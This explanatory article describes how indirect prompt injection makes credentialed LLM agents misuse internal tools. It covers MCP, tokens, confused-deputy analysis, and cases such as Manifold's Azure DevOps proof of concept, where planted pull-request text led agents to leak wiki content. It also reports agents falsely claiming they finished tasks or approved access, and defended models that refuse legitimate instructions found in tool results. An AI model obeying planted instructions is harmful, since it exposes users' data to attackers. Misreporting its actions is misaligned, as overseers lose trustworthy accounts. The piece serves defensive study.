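# How prompt injection turns an authorised LLM agent against the internal tools it uses

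## What is an LLM agent, and how does it use internal tools?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. On its own, it can answer questions about databases in general but cannot look inside a particular one. An LLM agent is an LLM that other software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model chooses again. Many organisations now connect agents to internal tools, such as their own code repositories, databases, ticket systems and email. The agent then holds working credentials and acts on someone's behalf. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places instructions in text that the model will read. If the model follows them, the agent sends the internal tools harmful requests that it has permission to make.

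*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges that "agent" has no settled definition and uses the word for a system that pursues a user's goals by means of external tools. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) has stricter criteria. It requires the system to take in information from its surroundings, keep track of its state over several turns, carry out plans through sequences of actions, and change its surroundings by calling tools or messaging other agents. The last condition matters most for security. If someone tricks a chatbot, it produces bad text that a person still has to act on, whereas an agent's text can trigger an action without a person being involved.

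### One pass through the loop

When an employee on a support team asks an agent to summarise the open tickets, a program surrounding the model, which developers call the harness, contacts the ticket system. The model never contacts it directly. The harness also manages the prompts, the access to tools and the order of steps.

The harness begins by assembling the context, which is all the text the model sees when it chooses its next action. Here the context holds the operator's standing instructions, the employee's request and a list of available tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources, sets a format for this list. In MCP's *Architecture overview*, each tool has a name, a plain-language description of what it does and when to use it, and a schema for its arguments. The overview's example is a weather tool that needs a location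 and accepts a choice of units.

From this the model writes a tool call, a structured request that software can execute. For the tickets it might look like this:

`{"name": "list_tickets", "arguments": {"status": "open"}}`

At this point the tool call is only text. The harness reads it, finds the matching tool, attaches a stored credential and sends the request to the ticket system. The ticket system checks the credential, looks up the open tickets and returns them. The harness adds the returned text to the context and runs the model again on the whole context. The model may write a second call, for example to fetch the full history of a ticket that looks urgent. If it writes the summary instead, the loop ends because the summary contains no tool call.

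The credential does not have to enter the context. When an MCP client sends a request to a server over the web, it puts the credential in a header, outside the part that the model wrote. The harness attaches the credential to whatever call the model writes, so an attacker who controls some of the text in the context does not need to steal it. The tickets, which customers wrote, do enter the context, alongside the employee's request. They are untrusted content, meaning text that someone other than the user or operator could have written.

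### What the service checks

The agent is the client, the program that sends requests, and the program that answers them is the service. Before answering, the service has to establish who is asking (authentication) and what that party may do (authorisation). Web error codes distinguish the two, though their names are rather confusing. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the part of the standard that deals with credentials, assigns code 401, "Unauthorized", to a request whose credential is missing or invalid, and code 403, "Forbidden", to one whose credential is valid but does not cover what the client asked for.

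The usual credential is an access token, a string of characters that the client presents in place of a password. In the Agentic AI Foundation's walk-through of the process, a separate authorisation server issues the token, the client obtains and presents it, and the service validates it. A token comes with named permissions called scopes. One scope might allow a client to read files and another to write them. MCP requires the client to send its token with every web request and the server to refuse any token issued for a different server, so a token for the ticket system will not open the payroll database.

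That rule limits where a token can be used, but not what it can be used for, and it only weakly limits who can use it. According to the security guidance in Model Context Protocol (2026), an attacker who obtains a stored token can send requests that "appear legitimate to resource servers". The checks cover identity and permission but not the reason for the request. Someone without the authority to do something may therefore be able to trick a program that legitimately has it into acting for them. Such a program is called a confused deputy.

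An agent's token carries either a user's authority or the agent's own, depending on how the agent obtained it. Under delegated access, the user logs in through a browser, and the resulting token identifies the user and lets the client act on their behalf. With a service account, the agent has its own identity, and its requests are not tied to a particular person. The March 2025 revision of the standard, Model Context Protocol (2025), gives the example of an agent that checks a shop's inventory and does not need to impersonate anyone.

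This choice largely determines which tickets the ticket agent can open. With delegated access, it can open the tickets that the employee could open. A service account for the whole support team probably needs access to every ticket that anyone on the team might need, so the agent can open any of them, whoever is asking, unless the operator adds a further check. Delegation gives narrower access in this case, but an administrator's delegated token may give much broader access than a carefully restricted service account.

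MCP's authorisation rules recommend that clients follow the principle of least privilege by requesting only the scopes, or permissions, they need for their intended operations. However, when a server refuses a request for lack of scope, it can list the scopes required. A client acting for a user should then seek a new token that covers those scopes and all those it requested before, so that earlier operations keep working. Over a long session, the token can accumulate the permissions the agent has needed at any point, even if the authorisation server asks the user to approve each addition. Authorisation is also optional in MCP, so a server can comply with the standard without checking any token.

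### Hosts, clients and servers in MCP

An agent can call internal tools through any programming interface, but the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has become a very common way to do it. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced MCP in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. When the maintainers released the current version on 28 July 2026, they reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026). Downloads overstate use because automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly, but a number this large suggests that MCP is now ordinary infrastructure.

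The standard defines three roles. The host is the application that the person uses. It runs the model, manages the context, and is responsible for consent and security policy. For each outside system, the host creates one MCP client, a connector that talks to exactly one server. The server is the program that offers tools, data to read, and prompt templates. The *Architecture overview* uses the code editor Visual Studio Code as its example of a host. The editor might have one client for the error-tracking service Sentry, whose server runs on Sentry's platform, and another for a server that reads files on the developer's machine.

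"Client" has a narrower meaning here than in the previous paragraphs, since the MCP client is only the connector inside the host. The distinction hardly matters for the ticket system, because the host, model and connector access it as a single client with one token.

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The full history stays with the host. This protects privacy, since the ticket system does not need to read an employee's other correspondence with the agent. But it also means the ticket system cannot check whether a call matches the employee's request, because it receives only the name of a tool, some arguments, a token and a little technical information about the client.

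The separation between servers also ends at the host. The host typically gathers the tools of all connected servers into a single list for the model, and their results can end up in one context. The text of a support ticket from one server may then sit beside an email tool from another. MCP leaves it to the application's developers to decide how to use the model and manage the context.

### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

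The weakness is older than most agents. The security company Preamble reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Ten days later a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, used the phrase "prompt injection". The name caught on only in September 2022, when the software developer Simon Willison proposed it independently in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He was responding to examples by Riley Goodside, who had asked GPT-3 to translate a passage and found that it followed an instruction inside the passage instead. Willison (2025) has since credited @himbodhisattva with coining the term.

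Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a long-known attack on databases. A careless program builds a database command by pasting whatever a user typed into a prewritten template. If the typed text contains commands, the database runs them. Applications built on GPT-3 similarly pasted a user's text below the developer's instructions and sent both to the model as one piece of text. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the data separately, so that the database does not treat the data as a command. Willison hoped for a language model with two such inputs. In April 2023 he added a note to his post that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how current models are built.

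One of the first public targets of prompt injection was a Twitter bot that a recruitment startup released in the same month as Willison's post. The bot used GPT-3 to answer anyone who mentioned remote work. Strangers put instructions in their tweets, and the bot followed them. It could only reply, so the damage was limited to absurd posts under the company's name.

In these cases, the person using the application also wrote the malicious instructions, which is called direct prompt injection. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi, Mishra and colleagues (2023) studied attacks in which the user is innocent and the instructions come from someone else. They introduced the term indirect prompt injection for placing instructions in content that an agent or other LLM application will later read, so that it obeys them. An attacker could leave such text in web pages, emails, shared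 code or stored documents. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion engines and their own test applications, and showed that planted text could control whether and how an application called other services. Their demonstrations were qualitative and did not measure how often the attacks would succeed.

Assistants that could both read and send email were still mostly a future possibility when Greshake and colleagues wrote. The Frontier Model Forum now uses one in its standard illustration of prompt injection, in which an email from an unknown sender tells the user's agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker. Many people now use "prompt injection" to mean the indirect kind. In October 2025, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, explained prompt injection as attackers hiding instructions in websites, emails or other sources.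 He called it an unsolved security problem in the same statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced at length in *Prompt injection*.

In the ticket example, the attacker could be anyone able to file a ticket, even someone with no account on the internal systems and no direct contact with the agent. The employee asks for a summary in good faith, and the agent reads the planted ticket along with the others. If the model follows the instructions in that ticket, the agent is compromised, meaning that its actions currently serve an attacker's instructions although nobody has changed its software or credentials. The attack differs from a hallucination, which is a model error with no attacker behind it.

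People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, a habit Willison (2024) complained about. He defines jailbreaking as an attempt to defeat the safety filters built into a model, and prompt injection as an attack on an application that joins trusted instructions to untrusted text (maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces both definitions). The user attempts a jailbreak, for example to get an answer that the developer trained the model to refuse, but is usually the victim of an indirect injection.

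The distinction between jailbreaking and prompt injection is less clear for direct injection, where the user is also the attacker, and usage varies. Greshake and colleagues, for instance, counted evading content restrictions as a form of prompt injection. The difference still matters in practice for internal tools. A typical jailbreak asks for something forbidden, so a model trained to refuse can recognise a problem in the request itself. An injected instruction to forward an email or close a ticket asks for something the agent may routinely do on legitimate instructions, and it is often wrong only because of who wrote it.

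## How does text the agent reads turn into calls against internal services?

In the ticket example, the planted ticket is a small part of the context, but it can affect everything the agent does after reading it. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, describe the agent's loop in a notation that shows why. It has a symbol for each part of the context:

- $\sigma$ is the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions.
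- $\mathcal{T}$ is the list of tools.
- $u$ is the user's request.
- $a_1, a_2, \dots$ are the agent's actions so far.
- $o_1, o_2, \dots$ are the observations, meaning the text that each tool call returned.

Just before turn $j$, the context is

$$c_j = \rho(\sigma, \mathcal{T}, u, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{j-1}, o_{j-1})$$

where $\rho$ is the chat template, a fixed format that joins all the parts into one long text. The model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of that text, and the software draws the next action from these probabilities:

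$$a_j \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c_j)$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training, which stay fixed while the agent works. If the action is a tool call, its result $o_j$ joins the context for the next turn.

An injection changes one of the agent's observations, so that a tool's normal output also contains a string written by the attacker. The system prompt, the user's request and the model's parameters stay the same. This account assumes that the tool list does too, but that isn't always a safe assumption, because an MCP server supplies the descriptions of its own tools and a malicious server could plant instructions there.

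### From one observation to every later action

Suppose the agent's first action, $a_1$, is to list the open tickets. The injection cannot affect $a_1$, because the agent has not yet read anything planted. The observation $o_1$ then brings the attacker's ticket into the context $c_2$. In a clean run the model would probably write the summary now and finish, but with the planted ticket in its context it may call the email tool instead. That call returns a result, $o_2$, that the clean run never produced. The context $c_3$ then contains the planted ticket, the unwanted call and its result, and every later action depends on all three.

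The attacker does not have to control or even see these later observations. The services return true data about real records, and the agent uses it to work out its next step, just as it would for the employee.

The attack changes only the agent's context, so the compromise normally lasts only as long as the planted text stays in that context. A new session starts without the text, unless the agent reads the same ticket again or rereads notes where it saved the text.

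The model samples each action from a range of possibilities, so planted text makes an unwanted action more likely but doesn't guarantee it. An agent may ignore a ticket containing planted instructions on one run and obey the same ticket on the next. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) gives this as a reason to doubt any defence that consists of telling the model not to obey such instructions. They can be phrased in endless ways, and nobody can be confident that the warning will work against all of them every time.

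For each run, Dhouib and colleagues record separately whether the agent fulfilled the user's request and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. They tested an undefended Gemma-4-12B model on AgentDyn, a benchmark of simulated shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks. Under attack, the agent completed the user's task in 55.5% of runs and achieved the attacker's goal in 53.4%. These figures add up to 108.9%, so the agent must have done both in at least 8.9% of runs. An employee who receives a good ticket summary therefore cannot conclude that the agent did nothing else.

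### Why the model cannot tell who wrote what

Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the formal description, each token carries one of four labels: system, user, assistant or tool. These labels look similar to the separate data input Willison hoped for in 2022, because they indicate to the model that the planted instructions came from a tool and not from the employee.

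But the label only records the channel through which the text arrived. When the ticket system returns a ticket, the status field, a colleague's internal note, the customer's complaint and the attacker's instructions all get the label "tool". The ticket system may well record who wrote each comment, and it can include the author's name in its reply, but the name reaches the model as more text under the same label.

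Nothing forces the model to respect the labels, either. An operating system refuses any attempt to change a file marked as read-only, but a label in the context is only another input to the calculation that produces the model's next action. How much the label affects that action depends on the model's training.

*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) provides some evidence about what happens inside the models. Russinovich compared pairs of runs that differed only in whether the model followed an instruction embedded in a tool result. From these he extracted the typical difference in the models' activations, the numbers they compute while processing text. This difference works roughly like a "treat this as an instruction" signal. When he added it to the planted text, leaving the words and labels unchanged, the attack success rate rose from 13.5% to 55.8% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 62% to 83% on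 GLM-4.5-Air. It rose on four of his five models. The fifth, Gemma-4-31B, already obeyed every planted instruction in the test, so its rate could not rise.

Russinovich also examined a separate internal signal for a text's role (user or tool). This signal affected whether one model followed injected instructions, but it had no such effect in another. A model may therefore correctly represent a passage as tool output and still follow instructions in it.

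### Why the agent cannot ignore all instructions in tool results

Much of an agent's ordinary work depends on acting on text in tool results that reads like an instruction. Training the model never to do so would stop many injections, but it would also stop this work. In one of Dhouib and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to change an account password, and the service emails a verification code that the agent has to read and enter. Another task depends on an error message that identifies the corrected record to use. In a third, a teaching system will not open a course until someone publishes the syllabus. The agent learns of each of these steps only from a tool result.

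Models that developers have trained to resist injection sometimes pick up the cruder rule. Dhouib and colleagues gave seven tasks of this sort, with no attack present, to several versions of Gemma-4-12B:

| Version of the model | Tasks finished (of 7) |
|---|---|
| Original | 7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning (training on fixed example responses) | 0 |
| SecAlign++ (training to prefer the user's task over the injected one) | 3 |

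The pattern was similar with another model, Nemotron-3-Nano. On four tasks, the original finished all four, the fine-tuned version none and the SecAlign++ version two. Some failures were worse than a refusal. In the password task, the fine-tuned Gemma reported that it had finished even though it had not read the code. Dhouib and colleagues chose these tasks to illustrate the problem, so the counts do not show how common it is in practice.

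They attribute this to lopsided training, which constantly pushes the model away from following planted directions in tool results but does much less to encourage following legitimate directions there. The model most easily learns to treat tool results as information and never act on their guidance.

Dhouib and colleagues therefore define robustness in a way that does not reward this shortcut. Write $c$ for a clean context and $\tilde{c}$ for the same context with the attacker's string added. The goal is

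$$B_\theta(\tilde{c}) \equiv B_{\theta_0}(c)$$

where $B$ is the model's behaviour over the rest of the run, $\theta_0$ is the original model and $\theta$ is the defended one. In words, the defended model should do as well on the attacked context as the original model would have done on the clean one, and should achieve the attacker's goal no more often than the original would by accident. A model that meets this standard still acts on tool results, but the attacker's string makes no difference to the outcome. Testers can check this because they have both versions of the context. A deployed agent has only one, and no way of knowing for certain which kind it is.

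Knowing who wrote each sentence would help the agent decide which instructions to follow, but it would not be enough. If an employee tells the agent to follow the instructions in a document, the employee has given the document some authority, and obeying it is arguably correct even though someone else wrote it. Russinovich treats this kind of delegated authority as a separate problem, which his method does not try to solve. The problem comes up constantly in support work, where the agent's job may be to act on customers' requests. If a customer's ticket asks for a replacement part, the agent should perhaps order one, but it should refuse to give the same customer another customer's address, because the customer has no authority to request it.

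### What the resulting call looks like

An injection that works ends in a tool call, and the attacker may control more or less of that call. Russinovich separates three outcomes.

The most serious outcome is a tool hijack, in which the attacker chooses which tool the agent calls and what content it sends. For example, an employee asks for a summary of tickets, and the agent sends someone an email the attacker specified.

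In parameter manipulation, the agent calls a tool that the task requires, but the attacker chooses one of the arguments. If the employee had asked the agent to email the summary to a manager, the agent would instead send it to an address the attacker chose.

Contamination is when injected text ends up in a legitimate call that the attacker was not targeting. For example, an agent that copies a suspicious ticket word for word into its summary has contaminated the summary, but it has done only what the employee asked.

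Russinovich counts tool hijacks and parameter manipulation as compromise, but not contamination, which he reports separately. This seems right for measuring whether the attacker won, since an agent can quote an instruction without obeying it. Contamination can still be harmful, though. If the agent saves its summary to an internal wiki, another agent may read the planted text there.

Parameter manipulation is probably harder to notice than a hijack. A fairly simple rule could catch an agent that sends email when its task was to summarise tickets. A manipulated call uses the right tool at the right moment, and only a parameter value is wrong.

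Tool hijacks and parameter manipulation also seem to arise at different points in the model's processing. Russinovich could largely suppress tool hijacks by changing the model's activations while it read the tool result. For parameter manipulation, he used probes, which are simple classifiers, to look for the model's decision in its activations. The probes could detect the decision while the model was writing the argument, but not at the earlier points he examined. He concludes that manipulated arguments need controls that track where each argument came from.

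The same attack can count as a success or a failure, depending on how success is defined. Under Russinovich's looser definition, an attack succeeds if the agent performs the injected action, while the stricter definition requires the agent to deliver the attacker's exact text.

### A worked case: Microsoft's Azure DevOps server

In July 2026, Manifold Security demonstrated an attack of this kind on Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for storing code, tracking work and releasing software. An organisation divides the service into projects, and people often have access to only some of them. Microsoft's official MCP server for Azure DevOps lets an agent read proposed code changes, run pipelines (automated jobs that build, test or release software) and open wiki pages. Underhill (2026) reports in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* that the agent works with the permissions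 of the person using it.

The attacker in the demonstration needed access to only one project. They opened a pull request there (a proposed code change that a colleague reviews before anyone adds it) and planted instructions in its description. The web page that human reviewers use did not display the instructions, but the MCP server returned them to the agent.

A reviewer then asked a coding agent to review the pull request. The reviewer had access to a second project that the attacker could not enter. In the notation above, the request $u$ was ordinary, and the planted text arrived in an observation soon afterwards. The agent then accessed a pipeline in the second project, retrieved confidential wiki content from there, and posted it to the attacker's pull request, where the attacker could read it.

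*Invisible Ink* (2026), a post on the website of the security vendor Secure.com, dates Manifold's publication to 21 July and reports that the agent ran the pipeline and approved the pull request. The researchers got the attack to work with two agents, Copilot CLI and Claude Code. This was a proof of concept, and neither account mentions a real victim.

The attacker never obtained the reviewer's password or token. Azure DevOps received valid requests from an authenticated user who was authorised to make them all. Manifold's researchers describe the agent as a confused deputy.

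The calls into the second project were tool hijacks. The final comment is harder to classify, because a review agent may have good reason to comment on the pull request it is reviewing. If the reviewer had asked for comments, posting this one would have been closer to parameter manipulation, because the agent would have used the right tool in the right place but with the wrong content.

Microsoft had already built a partial protection called spotlighting into the server, which marks untrusted text so that models can more easily tell it from instructions. Spotlighting covered the tools that return pipeline and wiki content, but not the tool that returns pull request descriptions. Microsoft acknowledged and triaged Manifold's report. According to *Invisible Ink*, it had not shipped a fix as of 22 July.

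Two weeks later, Microsoft's *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server is generally available* (2026) announced the full release of a Microsoft-hosted version. The company had also reworked the tools in the version that customers run on their own machines, so the two now match. The announcement does not mention Manifold's finding or whether pull request descriptions now get the same marking as wiki pages. The hosted version checks users' identities through Microsoft Entra, the company's login service, but that would not have stopped this attack because the reviewer's identity was genuine.

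The demonstration depended on a person asking for a review. Underhill points out that if a team has its agent review every new pull request automatically, the planted text could take effect without anyone asking.

### The lethal trifecta, and harm without an outward channel

Manifold's agent had all three capabilities that Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Each is useful and fairly safe on its own, but an agent that combines them can follow instructions in a stranger's text to read a secret and send it to the stranger.

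"Externally" has a broad meaning here, because the confidential wiki content only had to move within Azure DevOps, from a project the attacker could not read to a comment they could. For an attacker inside the organisation, an outward channel is any place where the agent can write and the attacker can read, and a large company has many of those. For an attacker outside, Willison notes that almost any tool that can make a web request could serve.

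When researchers publish attacks of this kind, Willison writes, vendors usually respond by closing the outward channel. That protects the data in that product, but the model is still just as likely to follow planted instructions. The fix also doesn't protect people who combine tools themselves, as MCP encourages. A user might connect one server that reads private files, another that reads email from strangers and a third that posts messages. That user has then assembled the trifecta, even though no single vendor supplied it.

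Removing one of the three capabilities should prevent data theft by this route, but it may not prevent other kinds of harm. An attacker who wants to damage or alter something needs only a way to get text into the context and a tool that makes changes, since no data has to reach the attacker. Defra's *Azure DevOps Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, a British government department's guidance on using the server, warns that an agent might read a planted bug report and delete a repository as a result.

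The approval and the pipeline run in Manifold's demonstration were also changes of this kind. If the agent had been unable to post comments, the confidential content would not have leaked, but the attacker's pull request would still have gained an approval, and the pipeline would still have run in a project where the attacker had no rights. The formal description covers both leaks and changes like these because it defines the attacker's goal as a condition on the final state of the systems, which either a leaked page or a deleted repository can meet.

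Planted text can only steer the agent towards calls that its tool list offers and its credentials permit. In their tests, Dhouib and colleagues always include the tool the attacker needs, so that no attack fails because the tool is missing, but a real deployment may well lack it. A review agent with no tools for pipelines or wikis could still have approved the pull request, but it could not have run the pipeline or opened the wiki page through the MCP server.

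## Why do internal services accept a compromised agent's requests?

An internal service normally carries out a compromised agent's tool call because the call passes every check the service applies. Computer security researchers call this kind of failure the confused deputy problem, a term that predates LLM agents by decades.

### A compiler that overwrote the billing records

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy told what he called a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file for its optional debugging output. The compiler was stored in a directory called SYSX. It also kept statistics on which language features people used in a file there called STAT, so Tymshare gave it a "home files license", which let it write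 to any file in SYSX.

SYSX also contained BILL, the company's billing records. A user learned the file's name and told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler's licence covered SYSX. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

None of the obvious fixes worked. Customers had good reasons to send output to other directories, so the compiler could not refuse. Refusing to write to SYSX would have blocked people with proper access to it. Refusing only BILL would have left other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have had to keep a list of them up to date. The code was correct until Tymshare added the licence.

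Hardy concluded that the trouble arose because the compiler had two sources of authority. Users lent it their authority by running it, and Tymshare had given it the licence. It was supposed to use the licence for the statistics and the user's authority for the debugging output, but it had no way to tell the operating system which one to apply.

Tymshare first added a system call that let a program "switch hats", choosing one of its two authorities for each request. A request to write to BILL on the user's authority would then have failed. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and other things besides files needed protecting. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a resource and permit their holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and the user would hand it another for the debugging file. A user with no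 right to write to BILL would have no capability for that file to hand over, and knowing its name would not be enough.

Most of the story carries over to the ticket agent:

| Part | At Tymshare | In the ticket example |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy | The compiler | The agent |
| Standing permission | The home files licence | The token that the harness attaches |
| Person who set the deputy to work | The user | The employee who asked for a summary |
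| Person who chose the harmful action | The same user | The attacker who filed the ticket |
| Means of choosing it | A file name | Text that leads the model to write a tool call |
| Guard | The operating system | The internal service |
| What the guard checked | Whether the licence covered SYSX | Whether the token covers the action |

The main difference from Hardy's compiler case is that his user both ran the compiler and chose the harmful file name, whereas one person runs the agent and another supplies the harmful input.

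### Authority that comes with every request

The home files licence gave the compiler ambient authority, meaning permission that applies to every request a program makes, whatever prompted it. The program only has to name an object and an operation. An agent's token usually works the same way. According to *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems, an agent acts with the user's full authority whether it is responding to a user request, tool output or a file.

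Ambient authority is convenient, and it is often safe enough with ordinary programs because a service can assume that the client's code determines what it requests. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) identifies this assumption in services that hold data for many customers, known as tenants. The client names a tenant in its request, and the service checks that the client may read that tenant's data. To read another tenant's data, an attacker would have to change a conventional client's code or steal its credential. When the client is an agent, the model chooses the tenant, and anyone who can get text into the model's context can influence that choice.

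Let $p$ be the person the agent acts for and $\mathcal{E}(p)$ the set of tenants whose data that person may read. One successful injection can then reach

$$\text{Reachable}(p) = \bigcup_{t \in \mathcal{E}(p)} \text{Rows}(t)$$

which is all the data of every tenant in the set, even if the task concerned only one. If the tenants are hotels, an employee of a single hotel adds little risk. An agent working for someone who oversees a whole portfolio could expose every hotel in it.

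Baig and colleagues tested this with eight model configurations. In 41 trials, the agent received a plausible pretext for reading data outside its scope. It tried to read the data in 26 of them, and the service supplied it every time. The service checked the tenant correctly in each case, because the credential covered the data.

### Identity, permission and intent

Internal services accept a compromised agent's requests because ordinary access control checks only the client's identity (authentication) and permissions (authorisation). It does not check whether anyone entitled to request the action wanted it done. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the result as an authorised agent being used in a way that was not intended.

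Older software rarely needed to check whether a request reflected what the user wanted. When a person clicked a button and the program sent the matching request, the request was decent evidence of the person's intent. An agent's request is weaker evidence. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a valid token shows that a request comes from a known agent, but not that it fits the current task or has the right recipient. A permission scope for reading files does not specify which files the task requires.

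Newer identity controls leave the same gap, the engineer Nik Kale argues in SC Media's *After the identity fix* (2026). Short-lived tokens and signed records of delegation let a service verify more precisely who is making a request, but not whether anyone asked for it.

Some services try to check intent by requiring the account holder to press a button on a consent screen before an outside application can access the account. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, tested attacks on an agent operating the account holder's browser. In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of a web page, and text planted on that page led the agent to a consent screen, where it approved a third party's access. In the other, the user asked the agent to complete some setup tasks, and the agent registered an attacker's address to receive the account's billing notifications. Without a defence, the attacks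 succeeded in all 73 runs, with 53 approvals and 20 registrations. In 92 runs with harmless text in place of the planted text, the agent never attempted either action.

The setting favoured the attacker because the test server treated everything from the agent's browser as coming from the user and asked for no further confirmation. Some attacks failed when Hossen used other models or less direct wording, so the result of 73 out of 73 is not an estimate of how often such attacks succeed in general. It does show that when an agent can press the button, a press is no longer good evidence of the account holder's choice.

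The software on the agent's side often doesn't check intent either. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let developers limit which tools the model can call, but by default none checks the values in a call against a policy before running it. Developers can add this check, but they have to know they need it. Without it, a schema can reject an account number in the wrong format but will accept an attacker's account number in the right format. In a demonstration with a mock payment system, LangChain's default path ran a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker.

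Checking the user's intent alone would not be enough, because people can want things they are not entitled to. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee with no access to the HR database asks an agent that has access to show everyone's salaries. The database could catch this by checking the employee's permissions instead of the agent's. That check would not have helped in the Azure DevOps demonstration, where the reviewer was entitled to do everything the agent did but had asked only for a review.

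### Two identical log entries

Suppose the support agent can also issue refunds, and the payment service logs this line:

`09:14:22 client=support-agent user=r.mehta action=issue_refund order=58213 amount=240.00 result=ok`

The payment service logs the same line whether or not Mehta asked for a refund. She may have read a complaint about a broken lamp and told the agent to refund the customer. Or she may have asked only for a summary of the open tickets, and the agent issued the refund while preparing it because the customer had planted instructions in one of the tickets.

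The service can confirm that the token is valid and identifies Mehta, that she may approve refunds of this size, and that order 58213 exists and nobody has refunded it already. If it keeps a history, it might also detect that refunds have doubled that morning. But it doesn't receive what Mehta typed or what the agent read, and a single refund of ordinary size would not look unusual.

An investigator reading the user field might reasonably but wrongly conclude that Mehta had ordered the refund. If the agent used a service account, her name might not appear in the line at all. Surapani and colleagues describe an "attribution gap", in which a service has authenticated a call but nobody can trace it to a task that a person authorised. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their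 environments.

The evidence that would distinguish the two cases is on the agent's side, in the record of its context. Without this record, *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) warns, it is difficult to tell afterwards whether an injection or an ordinary malfunction caused the harm. The record also needs enough detail. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of an inadequate log that shows an agent called a database but omits the query and the returned data. An agent's tools can often modify the files that hold its transcript, as *Ring-0 by Default* notes, so investigators need a copy that the agent cannot change.

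The agent's own account to the user is not safe to rely on. When Hossen had the test service refuse the planted approvals, the agent still reported in two of the 53 final answers that it had approved the access.

### Fixed permissions and changing trustworthiness

In the survey *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) describe the underlying problem as a mismatch between trust and authorisation. When a program authenticates, a conventional system checks its entitlements and gives it fixed privileges, assuming the program will keep doing the job its developers built it for. But an agent's trustworthiness can change whenever it reads something. The ticket agent's token stays the same, even though the agent may deserve its permissions when the employee makes the request and no longer deserve them after it reads the planted ticket.

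Shi and colleagues divide an agent's work into belief (the picture of the world it forms from its context), intention (its plan) and permission (what the system allows). An injection corrupts the agent's beliefs, which lead to a harmful intention, and the permission check examines neither. In one case, an agent on a phone reads instructions hidden in a web advertisement and starts a bank transfer. The agent passes every check because the user has already allowed it to read the screen and open apps.

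The mismatch can also occur without an attacker. Shi and colleagues discuss a phone assistant that had permission to tap the screen. Reports in December 2025 said that when users asked it to get tickets in flash sales, it tapped so quickly that services such as WeChat and Alipay misidentified the users as bots and froze their accounts.

They propose that permission should depend on current trust. An action would go ahead without interruption only if

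$$\frac{T_B \times T_I}{R_P} \geq \theta$$

where $T_B$ is trust in the agent's beliefs, $T_I$ is trust in its intention, $R_P$ is the risk of the action and $\theta$ is a safety threshold. Text from an unknown web page lowers $T_B$, and an action that is hard to undo raises $R_P$. For the bank transfer, they set $T_B$ at 0.09, $T_I$ at 0.3 and $R_P$ at 1.0. The result is 0.027, far below their threshold of 1.5, so the system stops and asks the user to confirm.

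These values are illustrative, and they separate attacks from legitimate requests less well than they seem to. If neither trust score can exceed 1, a transfer the user wanted would score at most 1.0, which is also below the threshold. Asking for confirmation of every bank transfer may be sensible, but the decision to ask would then depend only on the risk of the action, not on the trust scores.

Shi and colleagues also prove that no procedure can determine, for every possible agent, whether it will ever take a forbidden action. Their conclusion that fixed permissions cannot govern agents seems too strong, because the same limit applies to ordinary programs, and a service can refuse a forbidden request when it arrives without having predicted it. They argue more usefully that permissions suited to an agent at the start of a task may be too broad once it has read untrusted content.

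### Comparisons with request forgery and SQL injection

Server-side request forgery is an older attack that also misuses authority. The attacker makes a web server send a request to an address the attacker chooses, often an internal system that outsiders cannot reach. The internal system trusts the server much as an internal tool trusts an agent. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) compare this attack with prompt injection. They point out that request forgery gives the attacker direct control of part of the request but requires knowing what the target expects, whereas an attacker using an agent can state a goal in ordinary language and leave the model to work out the request.

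In cross-site request forgery, a malicious web page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. The browser automatically attaches the visitor's login cookies, so the site accepts the request. Sites commonly defend against this by putting a secret value in their forms and refusing requests that lack it. As Hossen notes, tying requests to the site's own form does not help against an agent, because the agent opens the genuine form and submits it.

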